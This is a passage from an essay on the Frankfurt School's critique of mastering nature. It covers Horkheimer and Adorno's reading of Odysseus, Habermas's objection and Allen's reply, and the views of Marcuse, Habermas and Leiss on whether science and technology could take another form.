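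Horkheimer expected the repressed impulses to resurface, and he grouped social rebellions, crime and mental derangement under the name "the revolt of nature." His example is an adolescent who notices that the ideals his elders teach him conceal the rule of the stronger or the smarter. The boy may resist and have a life of conflict, or he may submit, and Denham says that oppression is at least as likely to produce submission as resistance. Like Engels, Horkheimer also wrote that nature itself seemed to be taking revenge, but he was vague about how.

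Horkheimer and Adorno argue that people who set out to escape being compelled by nature end up compelled by the organisation they built to escape it.

Some steps of this argument are stronger than others. The division of labour and the advantage that machinery gives its owners are familiar facts, and together they could support much of the conclusion. The origin in fear is a conjecture. Horkheimer and Adorno admit that the time before priests and sorcerers "is shrouded in darkness", and that nobody can know how much violence it took to accustom people to even a simple division of tasks.

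Their account of logic is weaker still. They adopt the sociologist Émile Durkheim's idea that the ranking of concepts reflects the organisation of society, but they argue that this ranking reflects power, whereas Durkheim thought it reflected solidarity. But a people with no chiefs would still need to know that every trout is a fish, so the order of concepts can resemble a chain of command without coming from one.

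Much of Horkheimer and Adorno's argument depends on human beings and does not apply to Omohundro's chess robot, which has no fear to overcome, no servants and no impulses to repress. If the robot gathers resources, the only part of the argument that applies is that it treats everything as material for a purpose.

### Odysseus and the Sirens

Horkheimer and Adorno's main example comes from Book XII of the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has to sail past the Sirens. No one who hears their song can resist it. They know everything that has happened on earth, including what Odysseus suffered at Troy, and they promise him pleasure. Horkheimer and Adorno interpret the song as the temptation to lose oneself in the past and give up the effort of being a person with plans. Circe, a goddess, has warned Odysseus, and he knows two ways to get past. He plugs his men's ears with wax and orders them to row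 with all their strength. He listens to the song himself, but has the men tie him to the mast, and the more it attracts him, the more tightly he has them bind him.

The scene combines control of nature, of other people and of oneself. The ship gets past a deadly danger because the crew obey their captain and nobody on board can follow his impulses. The rowers know only that the song is dangerous, not that it is beautiful. Horkheimer and Adorno compare them to workers who must look ahead and ignore whatever lies to the side. Odysseus hears the beauty but can do nothing about it. When he nods to his men to release him, they leave him where he is. Horkheimer and Adorno compare him to someone at a concert who cannot move from his place, and say his enthusiastic call to be released has no more effect than applause.

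Horkheimer and Adorno argue that this arrangement harms both Odysseus and his rowers. They quote Hegel on the lord who puts a servant between himself and things, so that he can enjoy them while the servant deals with their resistance. They conclude that the servant is subjugated "in body and soul" and that the master regresses because he loses touch with the work on which he depends. They may be right that both are harmed, though the harm to the rowers may have been greater.

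The episode is an excellent illustration, but it proves little. Horkheimer and Adorno call it an allegory, yet they also claim that the epic "already contains the correct theory", which is a large claim to base on a story. They also don't mention that in Homer, Odysseus tells his crew about the danger before the ship reaches the Sirens and asks them to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go. While the ship passes the Sirens, the crew therefore control their captain, on terms he has explained to them.

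The danger does not require a master either. Someone has to row, and nobody who can hear the Sirens' song can be allowed to steer. But the men could have drawn lots for the place at the mast, or everyone could have worn wax, and the ship would have been just as safe. Odysseus gets to listen because he was already in charge. Horkheimer and Adorno partly recognise this when they describe him as "the landowner, who has others to work for him". Read this way, the story supports the narrower point that people who already have masters will probably deal with a common danger in a way that keeps those masters in place. It does not support Horkheimer and Adorno's conclusion that culture and enforced labour both rest on an "inescapable compulsion toward the social control of nature".

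### Evidence for each reading

Other sentences in the chapter are just as sweeping. Horkheimer and Adorno write that human beings "have always had to choose" between being subject to nature and subjecting it to the self. They also say that mind does not exist without the mastery of nature. If both statements are literally true, every society with thinking people in it must control nature or submit to it, and the structural claim is at least half right.

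In the essay *Reason Against Itself*, Horkheimer wrote only that reason today "seems to suffer from a kind of disease", which could mean a recent one. He went further in a related book, *Eclipse of Reason*, where he traced the disease to reason's birth from an urge to dominate nature. He found the beginnings of modern madness in the first man who looked at the world in a calculating way, "as prey". Leiss, who quotes the passage, remarks that there is certainly no cure if this diagnosis is correct. The diagnosis also implies that no institution caused the disease, since the first man to see the world this way already had it.

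Horkheimer and Adorno put this most bleakly in a note on the philosophy of history, among the sketches at the end of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. They object to Hegel's account of world history as the progress of freedom and justice, and propose to regard the human species, with its machines and chemicals, as "the last word in adaptation". In their view, machines serve people as teeth serve a bear, but work better, and liberal reforms mattered to history chiefly because they removed restraints on machinery. They write that humans may eventually destroy themselves, perhaps along with the earth's other animals and plants.

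Horkheimer and Adorno also write in the note that a proper interpretation of world history would have to show the domination of nature asserting itself more and more decisively, and derive economic, political and cultural forms from it. This is difficult to reconcile with the first chapter, where they derive the detached, controlling view of things from the position of a landowner, so that the social order produces the attitude to nature. The Institute for Social Ecology cites the note as evidence of how historical their thinking was. The note is historical, but this sentence still derives the social order from the control of nature, as the structural claim requires.

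There is at least as much evidence that Horkheimer and Adorno did not think domination was inevitable. *The Concept of Enlightenment* describes the powerlessness of workers as the logical consequence of industrial society, but adds that this necessity "is not conclusive" because it remains tied to domination. They point out that a small part of the available working time could now provide a living for everyone still needed to run the machines, so scarcity no longer explains why the rest must obey. They write that poverty is growing together with the capacity to abolish it permanently. Near the end, they reject the idea that technology itself stands in the way of a better life and instead blame "a social context which induces blindness".

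Horkheimer makes the contingent claim just as clearly in *Eclipse of Reason*. He writes of man's "boundless imperialism" and explains that the human attack on everything outside the species comes from relations between people "rather than from innate human qualities", as Denham quotes him. The Institute for Social Ecology cites several similar passages, including one in which Horkheimer writes that the desire to extend human power over both the microcosm and the universe does not arise directly from human nature, "but from the structure of society".

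The 1944 version of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* referred to capitalism much more often than the published text, as the Institute for Social Ecology notes. Before publication, Horkheimer and Adorno replaced "capitalism" with "the economic system" in the second paragraph, and elsewhere changed "class society" to "society" and "exchange value" to "value". These edits account for some of the book's structural tone, because readers will take "society" to mean any society, whereas "class society" leaves room for another kind.

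The essay acknowledges that the book is "flatly self-contradictory on several crucial questions" and that its own defence is deliberately one-sided. This seems right about the book, but the two sets of statements do not all concern the same thing. The strongest structural sentences in the first chapter are about nature. According to them, thinking requires some distance from things, and people who did not control nature at all would be at its mercy. The strongest contingent sentences are about unlimited control and power over people. One can accept that every society must build shelters and store food and still deny that any society must have landowners. This division makes most of the first chapter consistent, but the remark about the first man and the sentence in the note on history still conflict with it.

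Horkheimer's *The End of Reason* offers evidence for the contingent reading by comparing the fascist economy with the one before it. In the age of free competition, he wrote, no firm was powerful enough to do without agreements with others, so humane standards restrained the pursuit of self-preservation. Once a few combines had beaten their competitors, they were strong enough to do away with the separation of powers and with legal rights and guarantees. Industry increased its control of nature in both periods, but the restraints on power over people held only under free competition. Horkheimer acknowledged that the very poor still suffered physical violence in the earlier period, but his comparison suggests that the balance of power between the parties made the difference. Bostrom later described a similar condition for artificial agents among rivals of similar strength.

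### Remembering nature, and Bacon again

Horkheimer and Adorno wanted their critique to prepare a "positive concept of enlightenment", free of blind domination. They come closest to describing it in the phrase "remembrance of nature within the subject". They meant that thinking people should recognise that they are part of the nature they control and that their own reasoning is a form of power. An engineer planning a dam, for example, might remember that she is also a creature that needs the river, and that the figures on her plan leave out most of what the river is. She could still build the dam, but she could no longer assume that the figures alone justified it.

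Horkheimer and Adorno did not want a return to an earlier harmony with nature, and they dismissed every mystical union with it as a deception. They thought that people could perhaps not stop their flight from necessity into civilisation without giving up knowledge altogether, but that they could stop mistaking the institutions of domination for guarantees of future freedom. They argued that concepts help with this too, because the same thinking that distances people from nature, or masters from servants, also lets people measure that distance. A landlord's accounts, for instance, are a means of collecting rent, but a tenant who gets hold of them can work out how much of the harvest he has lost.

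Horkheimer and Adorno thought this had political consequences, because people who recognised the compulsion in their own thinking would loosen a necessity that even socialists had "prematurely confirmed as eternal". This criticises the position Horkheimer had held in 1937. Marx had treated the realm of necessity as permanent and hoped to organise it better, but Horkheimer and Adorno objected that socialists had made the relation between necessity and freedom merely a matter of quantity. They do not explain how much necessity would disappear. In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer was a little more definite about what should replace the struggle of each against all. He wrote, in a line the Institute for Social Ecology quotes, that people can achieve self-preservation only "through social solidarity".

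At the end of the chapter, Horkheimer and Adorno return to Bacon, who had hoped for knowledge that kings could neither buy nor command. They say he got his wish, because this knowledge went to the bourgeois, "the enlightened heirs of the kings". The market then multiplied things and forces until kings and the bourgeois could no longer manage them alone, and everybody was needed. They suggest that people might learn from the power of things to give up power. Bacon's utopia had come true across the whole earth, they thought, and people could now see that the compulsion he had blamed on untamed nature "was power itself". Knowledge could therefore be used to dissolve that power, but in their own time it was being used to deceive the masses.

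This is a better answer to Bacon than the quotations at the start of the chapter. Horkheimer and Adorno grant that command of nature could have the result Bacon hoped for, but object that a particular class took possession of it. Horkheimer had said something close to this in 1935. Their reason for hope is less convincing, because a system may need everyone's work without giving everyone a say in it, as with the rowers on Odysseus's ship.

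The note on the philosophy of history offers a more cautious kind of hope, based on a lack of respect for whatever is firmly established amid general suffering. This hope doesn't depend on any assurance that better conditions are coming or would last. Horkheimer and Adorno distrusted every theory that made goodness a force in history, including Christianity and Marxist materialism, because people who believe that history is on their side find it easy to excuse what they do in its name. But their refusal to promise or prescribe anything leaves the reader with no way to tell whether a society that talks about remembering nature has begun to do so.

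### Habermas's objection and Allen's reply

Jürgen Habermas, a former student of both men, made the best-known objection to *Dialectic of Enlightenment* in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985). He accused them of a "boundless skepticism toward reason", a charge that the Institute for Social Ecology quotes and rejects. He argued that their position undermines itself. If all reasoning serves domination, so does the reasoning in their book, and readers have no more reason to accept it than to obey an order. If their own reasoning is an exception, then not all reasoning serves domination, and they need to explain why theirs doesn't.

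The objection defeats any view that simply equates reason with domination, and Horkheimer and Adorno sometimes write as if they held that view. In the preface, however, they have "no doubt" that freedom in society is inseparable from enlightened thinking, although they add that this thinking already contains the germ of its own decline. They call the first of these claims their *petitio principii*, the logicians' term for assuming what one ought to prove. This admission does not answer the objection, but it shows that they knew they were using reason to criticise reason and did not claim to stand outside it.

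They also argued that it was possible. Rulers want language, weapons and machines in order to control everyone, but these instruments work only if other people can use them too. An employer who wants his clerks to follow written instructions has to let them learn to read, and they may then read other things. In the first chapter, Horkheimer and Adorno call thought "the servant which the master cannot control at will". They concluded that the fact that a means works for anyone already implies a criticism of the privileged few who use it. This may be too optimistic about weapons, since a bomber works for anyone who has one but very few people do. It is quite plausible for arithmetic and argument, which are the instruments Habermas's objection concerns.

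In 2014 the American philosopher Amy Allen replied to Habermas that *Dialectic of Enlightenment* describes reason and power as entangled, but not inevitably so. They affect each other but remain distinct, and may be separable. On her reading, Horkheimer and Adorno can use reason to criticise the ways it has served power. The Institute for Social Ecology had defended them along similar lines in 1998, arguing that even where they call reason and domination identical, they mean an identity that arose historically and could be undone.

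Allen's reply answers the charge of self-contradiction and fits the preface better than Habermas's reading does. But if the entanglement is not inevitable, mastering nature has meant mastering people only under certain conditions, which Horkheimer and Adorno need to explain. They mention several possible conditions, including fixed property, command over other people's labour and the growth of monopolies, but do not say which would have to change or whether changing one would be enough. The Institute for Social Ecology takes them to mean that people must overcome domination of others, of themselves and of nature all together or not at all. If so, the theory is very difficult to test, because the failure of a partial reform would confirm it but success would not count as evidence against it.

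Habermas had a different objection to the history, which was that both *Dialectic of Enlightenment* and *Eclipse of Reason* took ideas that Weber and the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács had developed to explain modern capitalism and stretched them to cover all of human history. The Institute for Social Ecology answers that Horkheimer and Adorno found the elements of capitalism, such as private property, exchange and the division of labour, in ancient societies too, so Odysseus could reasonably count as an early bourgeois. A landowner in Homer and the head of a German cartel do both own things and give orders, but so do most rulers in the written record. The more broadly Horkheimer and Adorno apply the term "bourgeois", the less it helps the contingent claim, which needs some societies to be different.

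## Marcuse, Habermas and Leiss on whether control of nature could take another form, 1964–2007

Horkheimer and Adorno blamed a particular kind of society for much of the harm done by mastering nature, but they never explained which part of that mastery a better society would change. Three writers close to the Frankfurt School gave different answers. Herbert Marcuse thought a free society would change science itself, while Jürgen Habermas thought it would keep the science and change how people decide to use it. William Leiss, whom Marcuse taught at the University of California, San Diego, in the 1960s, thought people first had to work out what they meant by controlling nature, because the phrase obscured a conflict between people.

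### Marcuse's case for a different science

In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) agreed that pure science prescribes no practical goals, but he thought this neutrality had a social effect. If scientists describe things as having no purpose of their own, those things become available for any purpose, and in practice whoever runs the society chooses it. He acknowledged that the same technology can serve opposing sides. A computer can serve a capitalist or a socialist administration, and a cyclotron, which accelerates atomic particles, can serve a war party or a peace party.

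Marcuse begins by observing that modern physicists describe nature in quantities and no longer look for "final causes", the ends towards which Aristotle thought things develop. An acorn has a mass and a chemical composition, but nothing in its physics implies that it ought to become an oak. Nobody can verify statements about peace or justice by experiment, so they look like preferences. Marcuse thought this weakened opposition to the existing order. For example, a worker who calls a wage unjust seems to be expressing a feeling, while the manager can defend it with figures.

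Marcuse also argued that measurement had a practical purpose from the beginning. The philosopher Edmund Husserl had traced geometry to land surveying, and thought that Galileo adopted such methods without asking where they came from. Marcuse concluded that modern scientists see nature as something to predict and control even when they have no application in mind. He called this outlook a "technological a priori", meaning an assumption that shapes what scientists observe but does not come from observation.

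Marcuse then extended the argument to people. As scientists reduced things to measurable quantities, society came to treat workers as units of labour, measured in hours. A serf depended on a particular lord, but a modern employee depends on the market and the machinery, an "objective order of things" for which nobody seems responsible. Since the machinery also makes the employee's life more comfortable, resisting it looks irrational. Marcuse held that scientific method supplied the concepts and tools for this kind of domination.

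If the connection arose historically, people could end it. Marcuse thought that doing so would affect "the very structure of science". In a "pacified world", scientists would work in a different experimental context, arrive at different concepts of nature and "establish essentially different facts". He gave no example of such a fact. He admitted that readers could justifiably suspect him of wanting a "qualitative physics", and said he could only assert that he intended nothing so obscurantist. He also considered modern science far more objectively valid than anything before it.

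Part of this is surely right. As Marcuse noted, Galileo observed the same stars that people had seen in antiquity, but his different society opened up new ways of looking at them. A country that spent its missile budget on agriculture would learn different facts, for example about soil. But iron would still melt there at about 1,538 °C, and Marcuse's phrase implies more than a change in what scientists study.

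Marcuse's argument also leaves the main connection unproved. He asked whether one kind of measurement had caused the other or whether the link was only "sociological hindsight", and then set the historical relation aside. He showed that modern science suits people who want to control others, but it also suits almost anyone who wants a predictable result, including doctors and people planning a strike. Near the end of the chapter, he also wrote that reason as conceptual thought "is necessarily mastery, domination", because it brings particular cases under a general rule. If that is right, scientists in a pacified world would still be mastering nature.

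### Habermas's reply of 1968

Habermas answered Marcuse in *Technology and Science as "Ideology"*, an essay for Marcuse's seventieth birthday. As Delanty and Harris (2021) explain in *Critical theory and the question of technology*, he rejected Marcuse's hope that a "New Science" would make a new technology possible. He distinguished purposive-rational action from communicative action. In the first, people choose means to an end, and success depends on how things behave. In the second, they try to reach an understanding with one another, so success depends on whether others agree. A bricklayer's wall stands if the mortar holds, but her neighbours can still dispute whether she may build it on the boundary.

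Habermas placed technology under purposive-rational action. He relied on the anthropologist Arnold Gehlen, who had observed that people invent devices to strengthen or replace one function of the body after another, beginning with the hands and legs and ending with the brain. If technology develops from the way human bodies act, it belongs to the whole species, and no class or period could replace it with a different kind. According to Flood's *Jürgen Habermas’ Critique of Marxism*, Habermas thought the species had two distinct and equally basic interests, one in controlling nature and one in its own identity.

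In 1964, Marcuse had already considered a similar argument by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Piaget derived mathematics from very general actions, such as gathering things and putting them in order, and traced the coordination of these actions to inherited reflexes. Marcuse objected that this gave science a biological basis outside history, and he saw no reason why coordinated action should be mathematical by nature. The objection may work against Piaget, but Habermas needs only the premise that anyone who acts for a purpose has to anticipate results, and mathematics happens to be very good for that.

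Habermas still thought technology could do harm. He thought science and technology had been merging since the late nineteenth century into a leading productive force, and that politicians had begun to treat political questions as technical ones. For example, a council might treat a plan to run a motorway through a poor district as a problem of traffic flow, which leaves residents who aren't engineers with no way to argue about it. In a 1968 lecture in Yugoslavia, Habermas discussed science and technology as a "glassy background ideology", presumably because people look straight through it. According to his publisher, Suhrkamp, his remedy in *Technology and Science as »Ideology«* was to bring the power of technical control back under the agreement of people who act and negotiate.

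On this view, control of nature is structural and domination of people is contingent. Habermas distinguishes the two more clearly than Horkheimer and Adorno did, but he gives a reason to think only that human beings will always control some of nature, not that they must control it without limit. A family that needs a roof has to cut some timber, but that need gives it no reason to cut down the whole forest. A society could also decide, through the kind of discussion Habermas recommends, to control less.

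Delanty and Harris think Habermas was wrong to treat technology as outside social life, citing social media as a technology people use to communicate. They also find his position contradictory, because he regards technology as non-social yet also as a possible source of domination. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg makes a related criticism in *Questioning Technology*. He counts Habermas among the writers who give technology a fixed essence, and predicts that people will one day tell the same story about machines that they now tell about markets.

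The laws of mechanics do not require the manager of an assembly line to set its speed, or each worker to repeat one movement all day. Engineers could use much the same parts to build a line whose pace the workers control. Technology can therefore take other forms without any change in physics, so Marcuse may have been right that machines could be different even if he was wrong that scientific facts could be. Ben Agger (1976), in *Marcuse & Habermas on New Science*, defended more of Marcuse's position and argued that Marcuse was no more utopian or romantic than Marx in calling for a new science and technology. Even if it is fair, that comparison is not evidence that a new science is possible.

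### Leiss's history of an idea

Leiss finished his dissertation in 1969 and published it in 1972 as *The Domination of Nature*. According to Cupani's *Ciência e domínio da natureza* (2021), Leiss's central claim is that the meaning of this phrase only seems obvious. People have used "domination", "control" and "conquest" of nature for centuries as if their meaning were clear, so hardly anyone has asked who is in control or what complete success would look like.

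Leiss found three sources of the idea of dominating nature, the oldest of which is myth. Many peoples told stories in which metalworking was partly divine or demonic, and they performed rites to appease the gods before mining ore. Leiss thought a similar mixture of fascination and fear survives in modern stories about creatures that turn on their makers.

Leiss considered Christianity the most important source, because it made man lord of the earth on God's behalf. In 1967 the American historian Lynn White had traced the ecological crisis to this belief. Leiss agreed only in part, because Christian teaching also made people answerable to God for how they treated nature. According to Denham, Leiss also argued that Christianity had prevailed for much longer than modern science has existed and so could not explain what was new about scientific method.

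The third source was the natural magic of the Renaissance, whose practitioners hoped to manipulate nature by obeying it. Bacon turned this into a rule of method. Leiss credits him with separating the idea of controlling nature from the alchemists' wilder ambitions and making it respectable by joining it to Christianity. Bacon relied on religion to set the ends that science would serve. On Leiss's account, as the influence of religion declined, later generations kept the ambition but lost the ethical limits.

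Many of them expected the conquest of nature to bring social peace without further effort. Dumain (2009), in *William Fleiss, The Domination of Nature (1)*, reading notes that misspell Leiss's name, mentions the followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon, who in the 1830s looked forward to a time when people would exploit nature instead of one another. Leiss compared Bacon's *New Atlantis* with Thomas More's *Utopia* to show what this hope left out. More emphasised moral progress, whereas Bacon described technical progress and assumed that the people in charge of it would be responsible.

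Leiss thought that capitalism suited the idea of mastering nature but had not created it. Merchants and scientists both aimed to extend their activity everywhere, and neither accepted local custom as a limit. But the Soviet communists and the National Socialists also trusted in the scientific mastery of nature. This counts against the view that changing who owns the factories would be enough. It also gives little support to the structural claim, because all of these were modern industrial societies that had inherited the same idea.

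In the preface to the paperback edition, which Dumain quotes, Leiss wrote that one of the main functions of the idea of dominating nature was "to inhibit the consciousness of newly developing forms of domination". When people speak of man's struggle with nature, the mill owner and the mill hand appear to be on the same side.

### Everyday nature and the nature of physics

Leiss's main argument depends on distinguishing two senses of "nature". One is the nature people live in, with its particular fields, springs and winters. The other is the "abstract-universal, mathematised nature of the physical sciences", in a phrase that Denham quotes. A chemist can burn a sample of coal to calculate its energy content, and the result holds for similar coal anywhere, but the seam itself lies under a particular valley that somebody owns.

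Mastery means different things for scientific and everyday nature. Scientists master nature by explaining many phenomena with a few consistent laws. Leiss described this as casting a "veil of ideas" over everyday nature, an image Marcuse had also taken from Husserl. One person can learn a law of physics without depriving anyone else of it. Controlling everyday nature, in contrast, has generally meant that a person or group controls the resources of a particular region and partly or wholly excludes others from the benefits, which may include the means of survival. Leiss added that social conflict has marked every form of human society, and that under such conditions the natural environment is always either already private property or open to becoming it.

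Suppose two groups of herders use a valley with one spring. If one group fences off the spring, it gains control of nature by keeping the other group's cattle from the water. It also gains power over the other group, because it can demand labour in return for water. Doing this requires no theory of nature as raw material, fear of the unknown or advanced technology.

This explains how control of nature becomes control of people better than Horkheimer and Adorno's account, which drew on magic and general concepts. It also shows more exactly where Bacon went wrong. He believed that extending human power over the universe harms nobody, which is close to true of knowledge but false of things like springs and coal seams, which people need in order to use that knowledge.

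But Leiss's observation leaves it unclear whether the exclusion comes from social arrangements or from scarcity. If the spring has enough water for all the cattle, only the fence makes any go without, and a different ownership rule would fix this. If it can water fifty cattle and the valley holds eighty, some will go thirsty under any rule. Fair institutions could settle whose cattle go without, or persuade both groups to keep fewer, but they could not make the spring larger. Leiss thought that every known society had been in conflict, so the historical record as he described it cannot separate these causes. His observation therefore best fits the conditional claim, with the valley's water supply and its laws as the conditions.

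### Technology as the link, and a remark by C. S. Lewis

If scientific mastery shuts nobody out, something else must connect it with the control of people. On Cupani's reading, Leiss thought this was technology. He thought science, like art, religion and philosophy, partly rises above the society that produced it, whereas technology is much more directly tied to human needs and social conflicts. An engineer who designs a mine pump applies knowledge of the nature physics studies to the nature of everyday life, where some people already own the coal and others don't. An owner with the pump can reach deeper seams than his neighbours, who may be working for him after a few years.

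This put Leiss somewhere between Marcuse, his teacher, and Habermas. Like Marcuse, he thought modern science was instrumental in character, and he hoped for a science that did not serve domination. But he did not sketch one. He thought merely replacing one philosophical concept of nature with another would be too abstract to improve society, and most of the changes he wanted were to institutions.

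Leiss also argued that, strictly speaking, people can dominate only other people, because domination requires another will to submit. A hillside has no will, so it cannot submit when a company quarries it. Taken literally, then, "man dominates nature" describes something impossible, and the domination must be of other people.

To show where, Leiss adopted a remark by the English writer C. S. Lewis in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). Lewis argued that "Man's power" is a power that some men possess and may or may not let others profit from. His examples were the aeroplane, the wireless and contraceptives. People use aeroplanes and wireless sets, but are also targets of the bombs and propaganda these carry. People alive now can use contraception to decide whether later generations will exist, and selective breeding to decide what they will be like, while those generations have no say. Lewis concluded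 that man's power over nature is exercised "by some men over other men with nature as its instrument".

Lewis's remark fits Leiss's account well, though the two had little else in common. Lewis asserted that some people hold the power and others are subject to it. Leiss could explain why, since controlling everyday nature has always involved keeping others away from something they need. They also agreed that it is wrong to say "man" controls nature.

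The remark is too strong as a general statement. When a village learns to boil its drinking water, everyone in it gains power over a natural danger and nobody gains power over anyone else. Power over nature becomes power over people when a few can withhold the means or aim them at others, which is possible with bombers, which very few can own, but not with boiling water, which any household with a fire can do. Lewis's examples are well chosen because the people affected in each cannot easily answer back, and unborn people cannot answer at all. The remark therefore describes power over nature when it is unequally distributed, but it gives no reason to think the distribution must be unequal.

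### The cunning of unreason

Hegel used the phrase "the cunning of reason" for the way people pursuing their private aims bring about rational progress that none of them intended. Leiss reversed the idea and named his opening chapter "The Cunning of Unreason". Scientists and inventors had made modern science an outstandingly rational enterprise, and many of them expected it to make society more rational too. But "the rationalism of modern science and technology", in the words Denham quotes, "becomes caught in the web of irrational social contradictions".

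Each person involved may act sensibly. A chemist finds a way to make cheap fertiliser, a company sells it, and a government notices that the same process yields explosives. Its neighbour notices too and builds its own factory. Both countries are now less safe, though nobody intended that. Leiss thought the illusion included the belief that somebody was directing the whole enterprise, which kept people who spoke of controlling nature from noticing that they did not control the attempt.

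Denham finds another explanation in Leiss: the rational order of physics does not carry over to everyday life. Physicists can treat nature as uniform because they leave out whatever they cannot express in mathematics. Anyone who applies their method to a society leaves out the same sorts of things, but in a society those things matter. A planner may know exactly how much water a town uses and still not foresee that residents will refuse to pay for it. Leiss thought the best example was the persistent attempt to study society with the methods of the natural sciences.

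These explanations lead to different recommendations. If the trouble comes from applying a method where it doesn't fit, planners need more modesty and better knowledge of the people they plan for. If it comes from social conflict, better knowledge may make matters worse by giving each side stronger weapons. The account based on conflict explains more, because it covers both the fertiliser factory and the fenced spring. Without that account, the phrase "the cunning of unreason" only labels the bad outcome and doesn't explain it.

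### Leiss's remedy and Denham's objection

Leiss concluded that people should aim to master the relationship between nature and humanity rather than nature itself, which means bringing "the irrational and destructive aspects of human desires" under control. He called the result the liberation of nature, but he chiefly meant human nature. He thought the idea of liberation applies only to conscious beings, and he titled his last chapter "The Liberation of Nature?", with a question mark.

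The proposal could sound like the self-repression that Horkheimer and Adorno had described. Leiss tried to rule this out by calling for "nonrepressive mastery", guided by needs that people have freely worked out together. He also wanted institutions that spread responsibility and authority widely among citizens, because he did not trust a minority with such power. These institutions would fill a gap in Bacon's plan, which left the control of dangerous discoveries to the scientists of Salomon's House.

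It is less clear how anyone would begin. If a society in conflict distorts what its members want, they cannot easily work out their real needs until they have changed the society, and they are unlikely to change it while their wants are distorted. Leiss's formula also doesn't specify which desires count as destructive. The herders who fenced off the spring would probably say that they only wanted to keep their cattle alive. Still, Leiss's remedy addresses a problem that Habermas's does not. People who freely debate how to use technology could all agree that they want more of everything, whereas Leiss asked them to reconsider those wants. If they settled on goals that can be fully met, they would have a point at which to stop extending their control of nature.

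Denham is startled that Leiss, after so much criticism of the idea of mastering nature, returned to the young Horkheimer's hope for a better mastery in a better society. She mainly objects that he cared more about human emancipation than about the condition of nature, and so left the question of ecological limits unanswered. She compares him with Marx and Engels. The philosopher Ted Benton argued that they were reluctant to admit that nature limits the creation of wealth, and therefore could not explain ecological crises. Denham partly excuses Leiss because few theorists had studied ecological limits by 1972.

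Horkheimer had used "the revolt of nature" mostly for rebellions of repressed human impulses, and Leiss extended it to ecosystems. Leiss wrote that irrational exploitation has an inherent limit, because it can damage the cycles by which the environment renews itself. "Revolt" is a metaphor here, since ecosystems do not consciously resist, but the danger it describes is real.

Denham's objection still has force, because Leiss mentions the limit and then describes a free society almost without reference to it. A fishing village with no rich or poor, where everyone has a vote and nobody wants more than a decent meal, may still catch more cod than the stock can replace, because it has too many people or has counted the cod wrongly. Moderate desires make this less likely, but the villagers still need ecology to find out how many fish there are, and they may also need to give up some of what they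 had freely agreed they needed.

Leiss later took up such questions in two prefaces. Cupani reports that the first, for the 1994 reprint, discusses writers who wanted humanity to give up its claim to absolute dominion over the rest of nature. The second, for a later edition, deals with "eco-dominion" and people's moral obligations in the twenty-first century, according to Schweitzer Online's *The Domination of Nature*.

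### The essay of 2007

In 2007 Leiss returned to Horkheimer and Adorno in the journal *Fast Capitalism* and criticized them much more strongly. He started from Horkheimer's sentence about the first man who saw the world as prey, and objected that the theory "presupposes what it ought to prove, namely, that there is no exit". Critical theorists were supposed to explain how societies change, so a cause outside history was an especially bad result for them.

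Leiss also thought the word "domination" made no sense for most of the human past. Before modern medicine and public health, up to half of all newborns could die in their first year, and childbirth was very dangerous for women. As a typical person of an earlier time, Leiss chose Ötzi, whose body was found in a melting Alpine glacier in 1991, about 5,300 years after his death. Ötzi had a copper axe, a longbow, well-made shoes and medicinal herbs, but Leiss denied that these, or even later irrigation works and stone buildings, amounted to control over nature. He thought control began with modern science, when people started to investigate natural processes methodically, over many generations, so that they could reproduce them and change the outcome.

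Leiss therefore rejected the line that Horkheimer and Adorno drew from Odysseus to Bacon. He began instead with the French Enlightenment and the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote a history of human progress while hiding from the revolutionary Terror. Condorcet expected science to produce useful inventions and to spread the habit of asking for evidence into law, education and morals. The same mathematics that served physics, for instance, would also make insurance and pensions possible. Leiss called the first role "inventive" science and the second "transformative" science. He argued that over the past two centuries inventions had multiplied while the habit of asking for evidence had lagged behind, but that people could still, in principle, correct the imbalance.

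The imbalance worried him all the more because scientists had begun to apply their methods to genes and brains. This made Lewis's concern about one generation choosing what the next will be like a practical one. He imagined parents who see their children competing for places at the best schools with neighbours' children who have enhanced brains. The schools then raise their standards, and the parents have to pay for more enhancement.

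The objection holds against Horkheimer's sentence about the first man. He offered no evidence for it, and nobody could check what the first calculating human was thinking. The sentence also conflicts with his remark elsewhere in *Eclipse of Reason* that relations between people were to blame. Leiss is right to reject this bleaker statement, but he goes too far when he treats it as the whole theory. The Institute for Social Ecology also overstates its case when it says that anyone who finds inescapable domination in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* "gets the book's message backward", since some sentences in the book present domination as inescapable and others do not.

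The philosopher Steven Vogel had made a similar criticism in *Against Nature* (1996), and Leiss cites it with approval. Vogel took the project of enlightenment to aim above all at the domination of nature. He concluded that Horkheimer and Adorno's argument reaches a dead end, because more enlightenment could not be the cure and they did not want to go back to myth either. Leiss agreed that the theory had reached a dead end, but insisted that history had not.

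Vogel's criticism is easier to defend than Leiss's. Leiss's claim that Horkheimer and Adorno assumed there was no way out is unfair to much of what they wrote, because they hoped for one through the remembrance of nature. But a theory that offers hope without saying how to realise it is still a dead end in practice. Leiss's own alternative has some of the same problem. He saw little prospect of even slowing the pace of invention, and his list of what transformative science brings includes strategies for controlling behaviour.

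Leiss's argument about premodern people proves less than he needs. Horkheimer wrote about an urge and a way of looking at the world, and people can want to control everything while controlling very little. High infant mortality shows that parents lacked power, not that they lacked the wish for it. The argument also depends heavily on Leiss's new definition. In 1972 he had written that people tried to master everyday nature "in every stage of human development", by which he meant that they took a region's resources and kept others out. By that standard, a Bronze Age chief who held the only copper mine in the district controlled nature quite effectively. Leiss gave up this observation, the most useful in his book, when he reserved the word for modern science.

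He was right about the timing, however, and it matters. If people have always had the urge to dominate nature, the urge alone cannot explain why they gained so much more control in the last four centuries than in the thousands of years before. A defender of the structural claim can accept this and answer that the means changed, and that people used the new means as soon as they had them because the urge had always been there. Ötzi's case cannot settle the question, because he never had the chance to turn down the new means. To test the claim, we would need to look at societies that could have extended their control of nature and chose not to.

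## What history shows about societies that expanded their control of nature and societies that did not

Horkheimer traced the domination of nature to the first human being who looked at the world as prey, whereas Murray Bookchin (1921–2006), an American anarchist, traced it to the first people who gave orders to others. In *The Ecology of Freedom*, Bookchin (1982) wrote that the idea of dominating nature "stems from the very real domination of human by human", which he called "a far-reaching reversal of concepts". If he was right, a society without rulers would not think of ruling nature. This makes the contingent claim specific enough to compare with what societies have done.

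### Bookchin's order of events

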